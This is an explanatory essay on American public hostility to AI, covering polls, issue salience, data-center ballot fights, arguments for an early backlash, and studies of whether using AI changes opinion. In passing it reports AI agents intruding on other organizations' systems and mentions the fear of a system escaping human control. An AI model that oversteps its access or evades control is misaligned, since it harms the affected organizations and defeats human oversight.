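# Could public hostility to AI shape how societies respond to its discoveries and its pace?

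## What do "anti-AI sentiment" and "the pace of change" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that once required human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. In the 2020s it moved from laboratories into everyday life, mostly through chatbots such as ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. Many people dislike it, above all in the United States. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 57 percent of the American public called AI bad for society. Over the same years, AI systems began to produce discoveries, meaning scientific, mathematical or medical results that a system found or did much of the work of finding.

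Some writers think public hostility to AI could do good if it comes early, because it might lead to rules and caution before people depend on AI's benefits. Others expect it to delay cures without reducing the worst dangers. Both groups tend to treat "the backlash" and "the pace of AI" as single things, which causes some of their disagreement.

### Opinion and action

Jessica Baker, a realtor in rural Ohio, uses ChatGPT to write public records requests because she wants to stop a company from putting a data center in her community. (A data center is a large building full of computers; the newest ones mostly train and run AI models.) Gizmodo's *Some Locals Are Using AI to Protest Against Data Centers*, which retells a Wall Street Journal profile, also describes Jessica Sharp, a social worker who uses AI tools to transcribe activists' meetings and help with legal research. Salon (2026) reported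 that Baker also belongs to a petition committee whose members searched land deeds and pressed the county for information. Officials in one village had told residents that non-disclosure agreements kept them from explaining why houses were being torn down.

Calling Baker "anti-AI" would probably be wrong. She says she objects to the project because it threatens a slow, scenic way of life and may bring nothing to the people who live there. Someone who admired AI could object for the same reasons. She opposes a part of the AI industry and uses the industry's best-known product to do it, but neither is enough to establish how she feels about the technology.

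Anti-AI sentiment, as pollsters can measure it, means negative feelings or judgements about AI among the general public. These depend on which AI people have in mind. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two American surveys, 57 percent of respondents expected AI to be good for medical research and 6 percent expected it to be good for personal privacy. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems that would outdo people at nearly everything, though a person can hold that view and still be fond of a chatbot.

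People can dislike AI and still use it. Americans' use of AI rose while their views of it soured, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cyrus Beschloss, who runs an online marketplace where people can sell companies access to their personal data, partly for AI training, sees this as close to hypocrisy. He told an audience in October 2026 that the people who call themselves anti-AI are "using it", and TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) largely endorsed his remarks. But the charge is fair only if disliking a technology commits a person to giving it up, and it is hard to see why it should. A resident who stops using ChatGPT loses a tool without affecting the building site next door. Sharp said she used AI because the company had years of lead time and she was trying to catch up.

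Many people who use AI regularly still want limits on the industry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center classed people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Of these, 63 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 60 percent opposed new data centers in their area. Wanting rules is a view about government, and people can hold it without being hostile to AI, since those who value a product often want somebody to inspect it.

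People also differ in how much these issues matter to them, which political scientists call salience. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, describes an issue as salient when many people begin to attach greater importance to it. Salience differs from position, because two voters may both want stricter rules for AI even if one of them goes months without thinking about the subject.

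The point has a simple mathematical form. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, started from a standard model of voting in which each voter has a preferred position S on every issue and compares it with the actual position Q of a politician or a policy. The gap between them, |S − Q|, is the size of the *problem*: how far the voter is from getting what he or she wants. Each issue also carries a weight b for its *importance*, and one voter's weights add up to 1. The pull of an issue on the voter's judgement is then, in the simplest version,

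b × |S − Q|

and the "most important problem", the thing pollsters have asked Americans to name since the 1940s, is whichever issue makes this product largest. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a voter is 8 points away from current AI policy on a ten-point scale but gives AI a weight of only 0.02, while the cost of living has a gap of 4 and a weight of 0.5. AI's pull is 0.16 and the cost of living's is 2. The voter is twice as unhappy about AI, and AI has less than a tenth of the influence.

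Wlezien therefore warned that the share of people who name a given problem can change because some other problem got better or worse. This applies to any headline about AI's rise or fall as an issue. If a war ended, more people might name AI as the country's top problem even if no one had changed their mind about AI.

The importance people attach to an issue, or its salience, is also hard to measure. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) found the concept underspecified and at times contradictory in the research that relies on it, and Good Authority notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure it. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 35 percent of adults counted AI among the issues most important to them, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). Shortly after the vote, the Republican pollster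 Brent Buchanan said that AI had come last, at one percent, among the things that drove people's votes. These figures need not conflict, because people could choose several issues in the earlier survey, whereas Buchanan's figure appears to describe what weighed most. An issue can also rank low while gaining importance. Blue Rose Research (2026) placed AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the year than any other.

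Finally, backlash is hostile opinion turned into action, through votes, protests, lawsuits, boycotts and private refusals to use a product. The same midterms suggest that it doesn't always need high salience. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, compares Buchanan's one percent with the results of 41 local ballot contests over data centers, in which the side opposing development won all but one. Wlezien's formula offers a likely reason. When voters choose a senator, they weigh AI against issues that matter more to them, such as the price of food. A ballot question about data centers covers only that issue, so a voter's position on it counts in full, however little importance they give it. Small groups who care intensely can gather the signatures needed to get such a question on the ballot. Good Authority calls these groups "issue publics" and credits them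 with blocking policies that majorities support.

It is harder to say how much of the vote against data centers was a vote against AI. Residents complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, cautioned against calling those complaints irrational, while arguing that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Ballots don't separate the two motives, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the public believes. It matters less for the pace of AI, because a data center that is never built can't be used to train models, whatever residents' reasons for opposing it.

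### Three speeds

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told Newsweek that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. That probably describes the feeling accurately, but as a description of the technology it combines three processes that can move at quite different rates.

Frontier development means building AI models more capable than any before. A small number of companies do it. The big laboratories work with unreleased models for weeks before anyone outside does, and have early data on future ones months ahead, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Deployment is the release of a model, or of something made with it, for use. Diffusion is the gradual spread of the technology and its benefits through a population. OpenAI could release ChatGPT in a day, but the chatbot took three and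 a half years to reach a billion monthly users, which TechSpot counts as the fastest spread of any app.

A new medicine shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose an AI system proposes a molecule to treat a kidney disease. A company must then make the molecule, test it in animals, and test it in people, first in a few volunteers to see whether it is safe and then in much larger groups to see whether it works. A regulator reviews the results. If the regulator approves the drug, doctors still have to prescribe it and patients have to agree to take it.

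If the public turns against AI, volunteers may stay away from the drug's trials because AI designed it, which would delay the trials and then deployment. Or the drug may reach pharmacies on time but patients may refuse it, which would slow diffusion. Neither would necessarily delay a laboratory that is training the next, more capable model. Hostility could also slow AI development itself. If voters won a halt to the training of larger models, the drug would still exist and its trials could continue, but society would lose, or have to wait for, whatever the next model might have found.

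The three affect one another. Sales of today's products help pay for tomorrow's models, so a large enough boycott would eventually affect development too. Data centers are used both to train new models and to run existing ones, so opposition to them affects both development and everyday use. Other proposals are narrower. Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, wants a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before their release. Such an agency would act directly on deployment, but a company could still build a stronger model and use it internally unless the law also covered that.

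This matters because AI's benefits and dangers arise at different stages. People feel a benefit only after deployment, and usually well into diffusion. The gravest danger that AI's builders describe, a system that escapes human control, grows with frontier development and could arise before a release. A backlash that kept new drugs from patients but left the laboratories alone would therefore be a bad outcome even for someone who feared AI a great deal. A backlash that slowed the laboratories but let existing tools spread would have very different effects, though the two might feel the same to voters.

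### What it takes for a benefit to spread

The claim that hostility to AI does the most good early on assumes that AI's benefits will later spread widely and people will become less hostile. The number of users won't show when that has happened, because people who use AI may not benefit from it, may not notice the benefit, or may not attribute it to AI.

Some of the concern is about who gains. Baker's objection to the data center was about whether it would benefit local people, and Mamo heard voters elsewhere wonder who would benefit from a fast-changing economy. Even a large benefit may not win over the people who live beside the building if it goes mainly to shareholders or to a town three states away.

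Whether people notice an advance is a separate question from whether it benefits them. If AI made freight cheaper to schedule, every shopper might save a little without knowing it. Newspapers report the proof of a famous theorem, but almost no reader's life changes right away.

Credit may be the hardest to secure, because people can enjoy a benefit for years without feeling any warmer towards the industry that supplies it. A patient who recovers on an AI-designed drug may well thank the doctor. In Buchanan's focus groups, some participants were unmoved when they heard that data centers help to run GPS navigation and Netflix. They replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centers should be built. That is a good argument, since the benefits of existing data centers don't show that the next one is worth having, though it can also be read as a failure to give credit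 where it was due.

Beschloss taunted critics about hypocrisy, doubting that they would find it easy to choose between removing all data centers and keeping ChatGPT. The choice is an unfair test of their sincerity, since nobody has offered it to them, but it is a rather good test of whether a benefit has spread. A benefit has spread when many people would knowingly refuse to give it up, even to be rid of something they dislike.

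By that standard, AI in December 2026 is widely used, but its benefits have spread much less. More than a billion people use it. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter of all American adults use them every day. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Yet most people find AI only modestly useful, a cleverer kind of Google search, as Axios put it, while many of its builders fear that it could destroy humanity. Beyond the chatbot itself, most people could name little that they have gained from AI.

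Public hostility to AI has come before most of the benefits, which may or may not reduce it. The question is whether hostility now will change what societies do later, and whether that change will be for better or worse.

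## Why might a backlash be most useful before AI's benefits spread?

The early-backlash argument is the claim that hostility to AI does most good before AI's benefits have spread widely. No writer seems to state the whole of it. Pieced together from people who hold parts of it, it has five premises:

1. The public is hostile to AI now, while few people have felt its benefits.
2. As the benefits spread, either the hostility will weaken or the interests that gain from AI will become harder to overrule.
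3. Hostile opinion can lead companies to hold back, or governments to make rules.
4. Restraints that people win early will last.
5. The restraint is worth what it costs.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, at least for the United States. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year, in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each pollster worded the question differently. AI laboratories have noticed this hostility, and according to Axios they are unsure how to show people how AI might benefit them. Data centers make the problem worse because their neighbors see the drawbacks immediately, while the benefits remain distant and uncertain, as Gradient Flow's *Why data centers became the face of the AI backlash* points out.

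Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian, thinks the hostility to AI is unusual. In an interview for Aventine's *The Uncertainty Boom* (2026), she contrasted AI with the railroad. Henry David Thoreau could hate the train whistle at Walden Pond and still see what trains were good for, whereas many people now, especially younger ones, say of AI, "I don't even want this." Hindsight may make the railroad's benefits seem slightly more obvious than they were at the time. But if Lepore is right, AI's opponents have an advantage that the railroad's opponents lacked, because much of the public can't yet see what it would lose without AI.

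Support for the other premises is scattered. Several writers explain how hostility could restrain AI, and political scientists have studied why early decisions last. Most people who favor a backlash assume it would do more good than harm, while their critics expect it to stop AI before the technology has helped anyone. Surprisingly few people who write about AI defend the second premise, which is the reason to hurry.

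### How dislike could become restraint

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the fullest account of how public opinion could restrain AI development. In the polling it cites, Americans who expected AI to be bad for the country outnumbered those who expected it to be good by 18 points, making AI less popular than fracking and slightly more popular than race-conscious college admissions. Less than 0.5 percent of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem, but the post argues that sentiment this negative could still slow unsafe development through three mechanisms.

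One reason is that people with power over an industry find it easier to use that power when they expect public approval. The post's main example is Theodore Roosevelt, the US president who broke up industrial monopolies, known as trusts, in the early 1900s. Journalists sensed that readers resented the trusts and wrote exposés that would sell. The exposés deepened the resentment, which made harsher reporting possible and helped Roosevelt act. The post explains whistleblowers in the same way. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and Edward Snowden acted out of conviction, but the public mood gave them reason to expect an audience.

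This is plausible, though the post gives no evidence about what either man was thinking, and another of its examples comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario. A real case in September 2026 was more mixed. After a resignation went viral, many social media users attacked former employees and others who warn about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks, while accepting that the groups warning about AI are well funded too. Public hostility to AI can evidently help a whistleblower get heard, but it doesn't give them much protection.

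The post also suggests that corporate lip service might help, because companies like to please the public and executives who keep saying one thing may find it awkward to keep doing another. The oil industry's record is a reason to doubt this. Oil companies spent millions on green advertising in the 1990s, BP has styled itself "Beyond Petroleum" since 2001, and ExxonMobil published reports on climate risk in 2018. The post acknowledges that the advertising may have just defused public anger, but argues that the realistic alternative was no change at all, whereas a public promise gives activists and regulators something to quote.

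That answer overlooks the possibility that soothing words calm people who would otherwise have demanded a law, in which case lip service is worse than saying nothing. ExxonMobil is also an odd example, because it gave way after sustained pressure from investors, who, unlike the general public, can vote at a company's meetings.

The evidence is better for friction, the remaining mechanism. Public opinion can seldom create a policy alone, but it can make one painful to carry through. The post credits public opposition with saving Obamacare, the US health insurance law, from repeal in President Trump's first term, and with stopping an extension of the Keystone oil pipeline. Its AI examples are the bans on facial recognition in San Francisco and Boston and the resistance to data centers in Northern Virginia. Friction can work even if every measure fails, because a company that senses a hostile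 public has to consider that an official in a close race might make an example of it.

SpaceX has put that fear in writing. In a prospectus quoted in Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026), it warned that governments could restrict or prohibit AI if people came to see it as significantly disruptive. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX changed its plans. But investors were already worried. Morgan Stanley strategists wrote that community anger about AI, mostly over jobs and electricity bills, was a key topic in their recent meetings with investors.

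The post's most interesting claim is that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them. If so, being unpopular hurts AI more than being equally popular would help it. But this depends on what the public wants to stop. Opponents of a data center can try to block its permits. A laboratory that already has its computers usually needs nobody's permission to train a stronger model, so opponents would need a new law, such as one requiring safety tests. The public's ability to block things doesn't help pass that law, and the industry can try to block it.

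The Obamacare example also implies, though the post doesn't say so, that public opinion protects whatever is already in place, because it slows change. The people who resisted repeal were defending a benefit that many of them already had. In 2026, what is in place is often a quiet road with no data center. Ten years later it might be an AI system that a town relies on for medical advice, and the same resistance to change would then protect AI. This is probably the best reason in the post for acting early, although its author seems not to have intended it as one.

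On other points, the author acknowledges that hostility could lead companies to make a show of safety or work in greater secrecy, and admits to not knowing which complaints about AI would lead to good rules. The post recommends drawing attention to job losses, surveillance and decisions made by algorithms. Its author suspects that friction over these would also reduce the risk of human extinction, but offers no real argument for this. That is a large gap, because a ban on automated hiring, for example, would slow deployment but barely affect the training of stronger models.

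In the comments, a reader named Hruss raised further objections. Hruss thought that ill-informed attacks on AI, mostly over art, were driving people to join those who want AI to go faster. Hruss added that many people who dislike AI think superhuman AI is a myth that companies use to sell products, and that belief doesn't help anyone who fears superhuman AI. The author answered the first point by noting that the main accelerationist forum on Reddit had only about 13,000 members. That is weak evidence about how people form their views, but Hruss's evidence was weak too. The second point is harder to dismiss, and the author agreed that it would be bad to spread the idea that AI is useless.

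When another commenter wondered whether people in China felt differently, the author found a 2024 Ipsos poll in which 80 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about products that use AI, compared with 34 percent of Americans. Even a very successful American backlash might therefore restrain only some of the world's developers. In the same discussion, the author guessed that negative beliefs about AI would prove more stable than positive ones as evidence came in. If that is right, there is less reason to hurry to use the backlash before AI's benefits spread.

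Other writers disagree about how much hostility could achieve. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that public disgust could slow AI more than a formal moratorium would. The programmer Alice Cecile shares much of the anger but thinks it won't succeed. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), she argues that nobody can boycott AI out of existence and that governments can barely regulate it "in any way that matters".

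Hostility might also lead to a cruder response than the LessWrong post envisions. *Artificial Debates*, a newsletter essay, predicts that some opportunistic political force will build a professional movement around anti-AI feeling and demand a ban, since a radical message is easier to communicate than a careful one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that some of AI's opponents celebrated and safety groups condemned. It suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm about AI before there was a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action. On this view, people will act on their anger in any case, so the useful work is to build political outlets for it.

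### Buying time and running out of it

Lepore defends the backlash on democratic grounds. In her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, she argues that private companies are taking over functions of government without anyone's consent. She called the result "government by machine instead of government by consent" in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, transcribed in NSPR's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026). She objects that voters never got to decide, but she doesn't oppose new technology as such. She told Aventine that the census and veterans' benefits had depended on machines for generations.

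One argument is that a backlash gives voters and legislatures time to catch up. Park (2026), in *Dr. Jill Lepore*, reports that Lepore told the *Decoder* podcast in July that resistance from workers, artists and others was giving democratic institutions time. She also reportedly said that technologies that meet early resistance tend to fit more safely into society. Park's summary is second-hand, gives no examples of such technologies and misdates her book, so it is weak evidence for the exact claim. But she has said similar things elsewhere. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she said that companies had seemed to be winning when she wrote the book in the summer of 2025. A year later, she thought one could "hear the screaming of the brakes", with voters of both parties recalling officials who had approved data centers.

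Delaying AI is only useful if somebody uses the time. In the NPR interview, Lepore said she would like to see people sitting in a room together with better information from reputable journalists and news organizations. A recall election isn't quite that, because it can remove an official who approved a data center but doesn't settle who should inspect AI models or what they should look for. She may be right that the data center fights count as real deliberation, yet they could also use up public energy on zoning. According to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*, her book closes with a "growing and increasingly noisy tech backlash" and also warns that "nobody should trust historians to make predictions".

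In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites estimates that the capabilities of leading AI models have been doubling about every four months. At that pace, the best models would be some 250 times more capable by the election. He thinks that jobs will disappear and that people who lose their livelihoods "will not be mollified by macroeconomic arguments about productivity gains". In his view, near-zero federal regulation can't survive that much anger. According to the essay's summary, "the window for designing [AI policy] proactively is closing fast".

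McGuire treats public anger mainly as a deadline. He expects hostility to grow until it forces politicians to act in a rush, and he wants good policy in place before then. This is nearly the reverse of the early-backlash argument, though the two sound alike. He favors government tests of advanced models before their release, limits on AI surveillance and wider sharing of the profits. He calls a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable and wants the United States to keep its lead over China. Someone who wanted a moratorium and believed his forecast might sensibly wait until 2028.

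A 2023-era post about AI scares, written soon after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its early users, describes yet another kind of deadline.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* warns that opinions about AI may harden along party lines, as American opinions about climate change did even while scientists were coming to agree. It therefore urges people who fear AI to persuade the public before that happens. Afterward, the public could still be hostile to AI but no longer open to persuasion.

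Benefits may also fail to win people over. *AI populism's warning shots* describes people who see AI as a project that billionaires are forcing on everyone else, and who "don't really care whether ChatGPT is personally useful". If most of AI's opponents think this way, a cure for a disease might not change their minds much, but it's unclear how many do.

### Why early decisions might count for more

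The best-known theory about the timing of such decisions comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. To avoid a technology's bad effects, a society has to know about them while it can still change the technology. Collingridge noticed that this is seldom possible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a new technology is easy to change, but its effects appear only when people have deployed it widely and built it into their social and economic life. Genus and Stirling quote Collingridge in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

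The second half of this dilemma is a reason to act early. A hospital that has rebuilt its records around an AI system can't easily go back, and its managers will oppose any rule requiring it to. Collingridge thinks competition makes this worse, because rivals racing to develop one approach stop considering others. Hendrix reports that when Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

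The first half is the weak point of any case for acting early, since early rules are made in ignorance.

A legislature that wrote strict AI rules in 2015 would probably have had self-driving cars in mind and overlooked chatbots. By late 2026 legislators knew more. Hendrix mentions several incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' systems, so they had at least some real harms to study. They knew far less about the catastrophes that worry AI's builders most.

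Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted them to keep several options open and avoid sinking money into things they could not later change. He identified warning signs in projects such as nuclear power and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. A big AI data center has all of these, so its opponents have a respectable argument that doesn't depend on disliking AI.

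The same advice conflicts with the argument for an early backlash, however. If legislators know little, their rules should be easy to undo, but the argument depends on early victories lasting. A permanent ban might be badly wrong. A law that created a testing agency and let it revise its tests as it learned more looks like a better compromise.

Whether such victories last depends on policy feedback, the way a policy or benefit creates groups that defend it. Pierson (1993) reviewed the research in *When Effect Becomes Cause*. After the American Civil War, legislators made veterans' pensions more generous, and the veterans organized to demand still more. Policies can also lead people into commitments that are hard to reverse. US Social Security uses the contributions of today's workers to pay today's pensioners, so a switch to private savings would force one generation to pay for both its parents'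 retirement and its own. This helps explain why Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system. In Britain, where no comparable scheme had matured, Margaret Thatcher privatized much of pension provision.

Pierson was writing about government policies, and AI's benefits come mostly from companies, but his idea can reasonably be stretched to cover AI because he borrowed part of it from economists who study technology. They had asked why the QWERTY keyboard survived when better layouts existed, and found that a technology tends to become locked in when it costs a lot to set up, people get better at using it, they gain by using what others use, and they expect it to beat the alternatives. AI meets at least the first two conditions. People can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes, but that doesn't mean they could give up chatbots as easily.

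If many people came to rely on AI, they would defend it. But if a government began inspecting AI models before that happened, the inspectors would defend the rules to protect their jobs, and companies that had paid to comply would not want cheaper rivals to escape them. Pierson expects policies to have the largest effect where interest groups are not yet well established, because even a small head start tends to reinforce itself. His argument is the best scholarly support for the idea that early restraints last.

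This support is still modest. Asked how common these effects are, Pierson answered that "we do not know". Rules can also prompt their opponents to organize, as in the 1970s, when American laws that covered many industries at once led businesses to band together and lobby against them. And a moratorium gives people few benefits they would notice. Veterans knew who paid their pensions, but a halt to training larger models would mostly spare people something they never saw. Ten years later, an inspection system would probably be easier to defend than a moratorium. The head start may also be shrinking, if Johnston is right about how actively the industry and its allies have begun to fight.

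### How long would the window stay open?

An invented example shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose that 65 percent of people want limits on AI at first, and that support falls as more people benefit. If *b* is the share of people who benefit, from 0 to 1, let

support = 65 − 30*b*

Suppose also that *b* follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and reaches one half in year 5. Support in that year is 65 − 15, or 50 percent, which is no longer a majority, so anyone who needs one to pass a law has five years to do it.

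Suppose AI also harms people in ways they can feel, such as taking their jobs, and the harm spreads along the same curve, adding back 25*b* points. Support becomes 65 − 5*b*. It can't fall below 60 percent, even when AI has reached everybody, so the window never closes.

| Year | Share who benefit | Support, benefits only | Support, benefits and harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 12% | 61% | 64% |
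| 5 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 7 | 88% | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 99% | 35% | 60% |

Harms that add back at least 15 points, half of what the benefits take away, are enough to keep support from dropping below 50 percent. If the harms spread two years ahead of the benefits, support rises to about 75 percent in year 4 before it declines. McGuire expects a future closer to this one, in which the best moment for a backlash comes later.

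The window for passing a rule can also close while opinion barely moves. In a version of the example that keeps the harms, support stays above 60 percent, but AI's defenders grow stronger as it spreads, because they hire lobbyists and hospitals and employers join them. The support needed to pass a rule rises from 50 to 70 percent, following 50 + 20*b*. Actual support falls short of that once *b* passes 0.6, about five months after the five-year mark.

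 Most people would still want limits, and they would no longer get them.

The timing claim therefore depends on the second premise. Without it, the other four could all be true and a backlash would be just as useful in 2036 as in 2026. There might still be reason to hurry, because a dangerous system could arrive before then, but that reason would not depend on the spread of benefits. Collingridge and Pierson support the premise's claim about interests, but its claim about opinion rests so far on little more than the hunch that people come to like what helps them.

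## How has opinion of AI changed as more people have used it?

Many more Americans use AI than did a few years ago, but so far they haven't warmed to it. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were mainly concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18 to 9 percent.

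Concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, which accounts for nearly all of its increase. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but most people had not tried it when opinion turned. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of adults had used it in 2023 and 44 percent had by February 2026, though Pew changed the wording of that question in the last year. After 2023, concern barely changed while use more than doubled. Most of the people who turned against AI in that first year were probably reacting to what they had heard about it.

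| Year | Mainly concerned, all adults | Mainly concerned, ages 18–29 | Mainly concerned, ages 50–64 | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

Average concern has been steady since 2023 largely because two age groups moved in opposite directions. Adults under 30 grew more concerned, while those aged 50 to 64 grew less so. This suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily make people like it more, since younger people use it more: 57 percent of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults. Young people may have a particular reason to worry because many are looking for a first job. In 2026, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up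 from 61 percent two years earlier. McClain and Park don't explain why adults aged 50 to 64 have become less concerned.

The polling company Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of American adults chose "more harm" in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026, so almost all of the earlier improvement was lost in a single year. Pew found hardly any change over the years when Gallup's respondents were growing more favorable. Perhaps some people decided that AI was doing less harm than they had feared but still felt uneasy about where it was going. The two series agree about young adults. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47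 percent in 2026.

The most recent large poll on the pace of AI comes from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of the 2,140 adults surveyed between September 24 and 28, 2026 said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too fast. Pew found almost the same total, 63 percent, in February, so September's calls for a slowdown don't seem to have shifted many people, although the comparison is inexact because Pew also let respondents say they weren't sure. Pace may not be what bothers younger adults most. YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right speed, compared with 18 percent of older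 adults.

### Does using AI make people like it?

People who use AI tend to like it better than people who don't. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, matching their sample to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. They asked respondents how often they used a writing tool such as ChatGPT and how worried they were about eight possible developments, including faked election recordings and robots that look after the elderly.

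They then compared people with and without experience of AI, allowing for differences in education, income, party, trust in science and other factors. People with experience scored 0.86 points higher on support for developing AI further, on a seven-point scale, but only 0.26 points lower on concern about the eight outcomes.

People who already like the idea of AI are more likely to try it, so favorable opinions among users don't show that using AI wins people over, or that opposition will shrink as use spreads. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, a 2026 study of AI in transport, notes that a survey taken at one time can't distinguish the effect of use on attitudes from the effect of attitudes on use.

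Comparing the opinions of people who use AI with those of people who don't can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 40 people in a town of 100 like AI, 60 dislike it, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 28 of those who like AI and 12 of those who dislike it use a chatbot, a poll would find that 70 percent of users like AI (28 out of 40), compared with 20 percent of non-users (12 out of 60). Using AI did not cause this 50-point gap.

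Now suppose chatbots spread until 36 people in each camp use one. Half of the 72 users like AI, compared with 4 of the 28 non-users, or 14 percent. Use has nearly doubled and the gap between users and non-users is still large, but the number of people in the town who like AI is still 40. This resembles what Pew has found since 2023. Pew's figures would also fit if using AI made people like it more and news about jobs made them like it less, with the two effects roughly canceling out, and we can't tell from national averages which explanation is right.

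In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed Swiss adults before and after ChatGPT's release. They questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked both groups how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

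Across the seven cases, the average share of answers calling the use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 percent. Average acceptance fell significantly in four or five of the cases (the paper gives both counts), and the share of answers saying only humans should decide rose from 18 to 26 percent.

By the second survey, about 45 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT, so a population can become more negative about AI even as more people use it. But the researchers surveyed different people each time, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's opinion had worsened after trying it. Swiss news coverage of AI had also tripled between the surveys. Graduates' views stayed fairly stable while less educated people became more critical. If graduates were also quicker to take up ChatGPT, opinion may have worsened mostly among people who had only read about it, though this is a guess.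 The seven decisions in the survey are also not ones people ask a chatbot to make for them, and someone can be grateful for help with a difficult email and still not want software to decide who gets parole.

To measure how using AI changes people's opinion of it, researchers have to decide who uses it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with 1,041 working-age British adults in July 2023. Everyone did three office-like tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

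People in the ChatGPT group were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. The researchers had predicted that this group would become more fearful for their jobs and more negative about AI, but neither happened.

This study is the best evidence that using AI makes people friendlier to it, and its finding about government limits is what we would expect if the early-backlash argument is right. But the session took only about half an hour, and the researchers asked their questions right afterward. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, so it can't show how determined non-users would have reacted. The ChatGPT group also favored more generous social policy, perhaps because they expected trouble for other workers while feeling safe themselves.

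A smaller experiment gave less support to the idea that a good experience with AI improves people's opinion of AI as a whole. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants talk briefly to a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had never used one. Their paper is titled *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. As the title indicates, the conversation affected "local" sentiments, roughly those about the encounter itself, but not feelings about AI in general.

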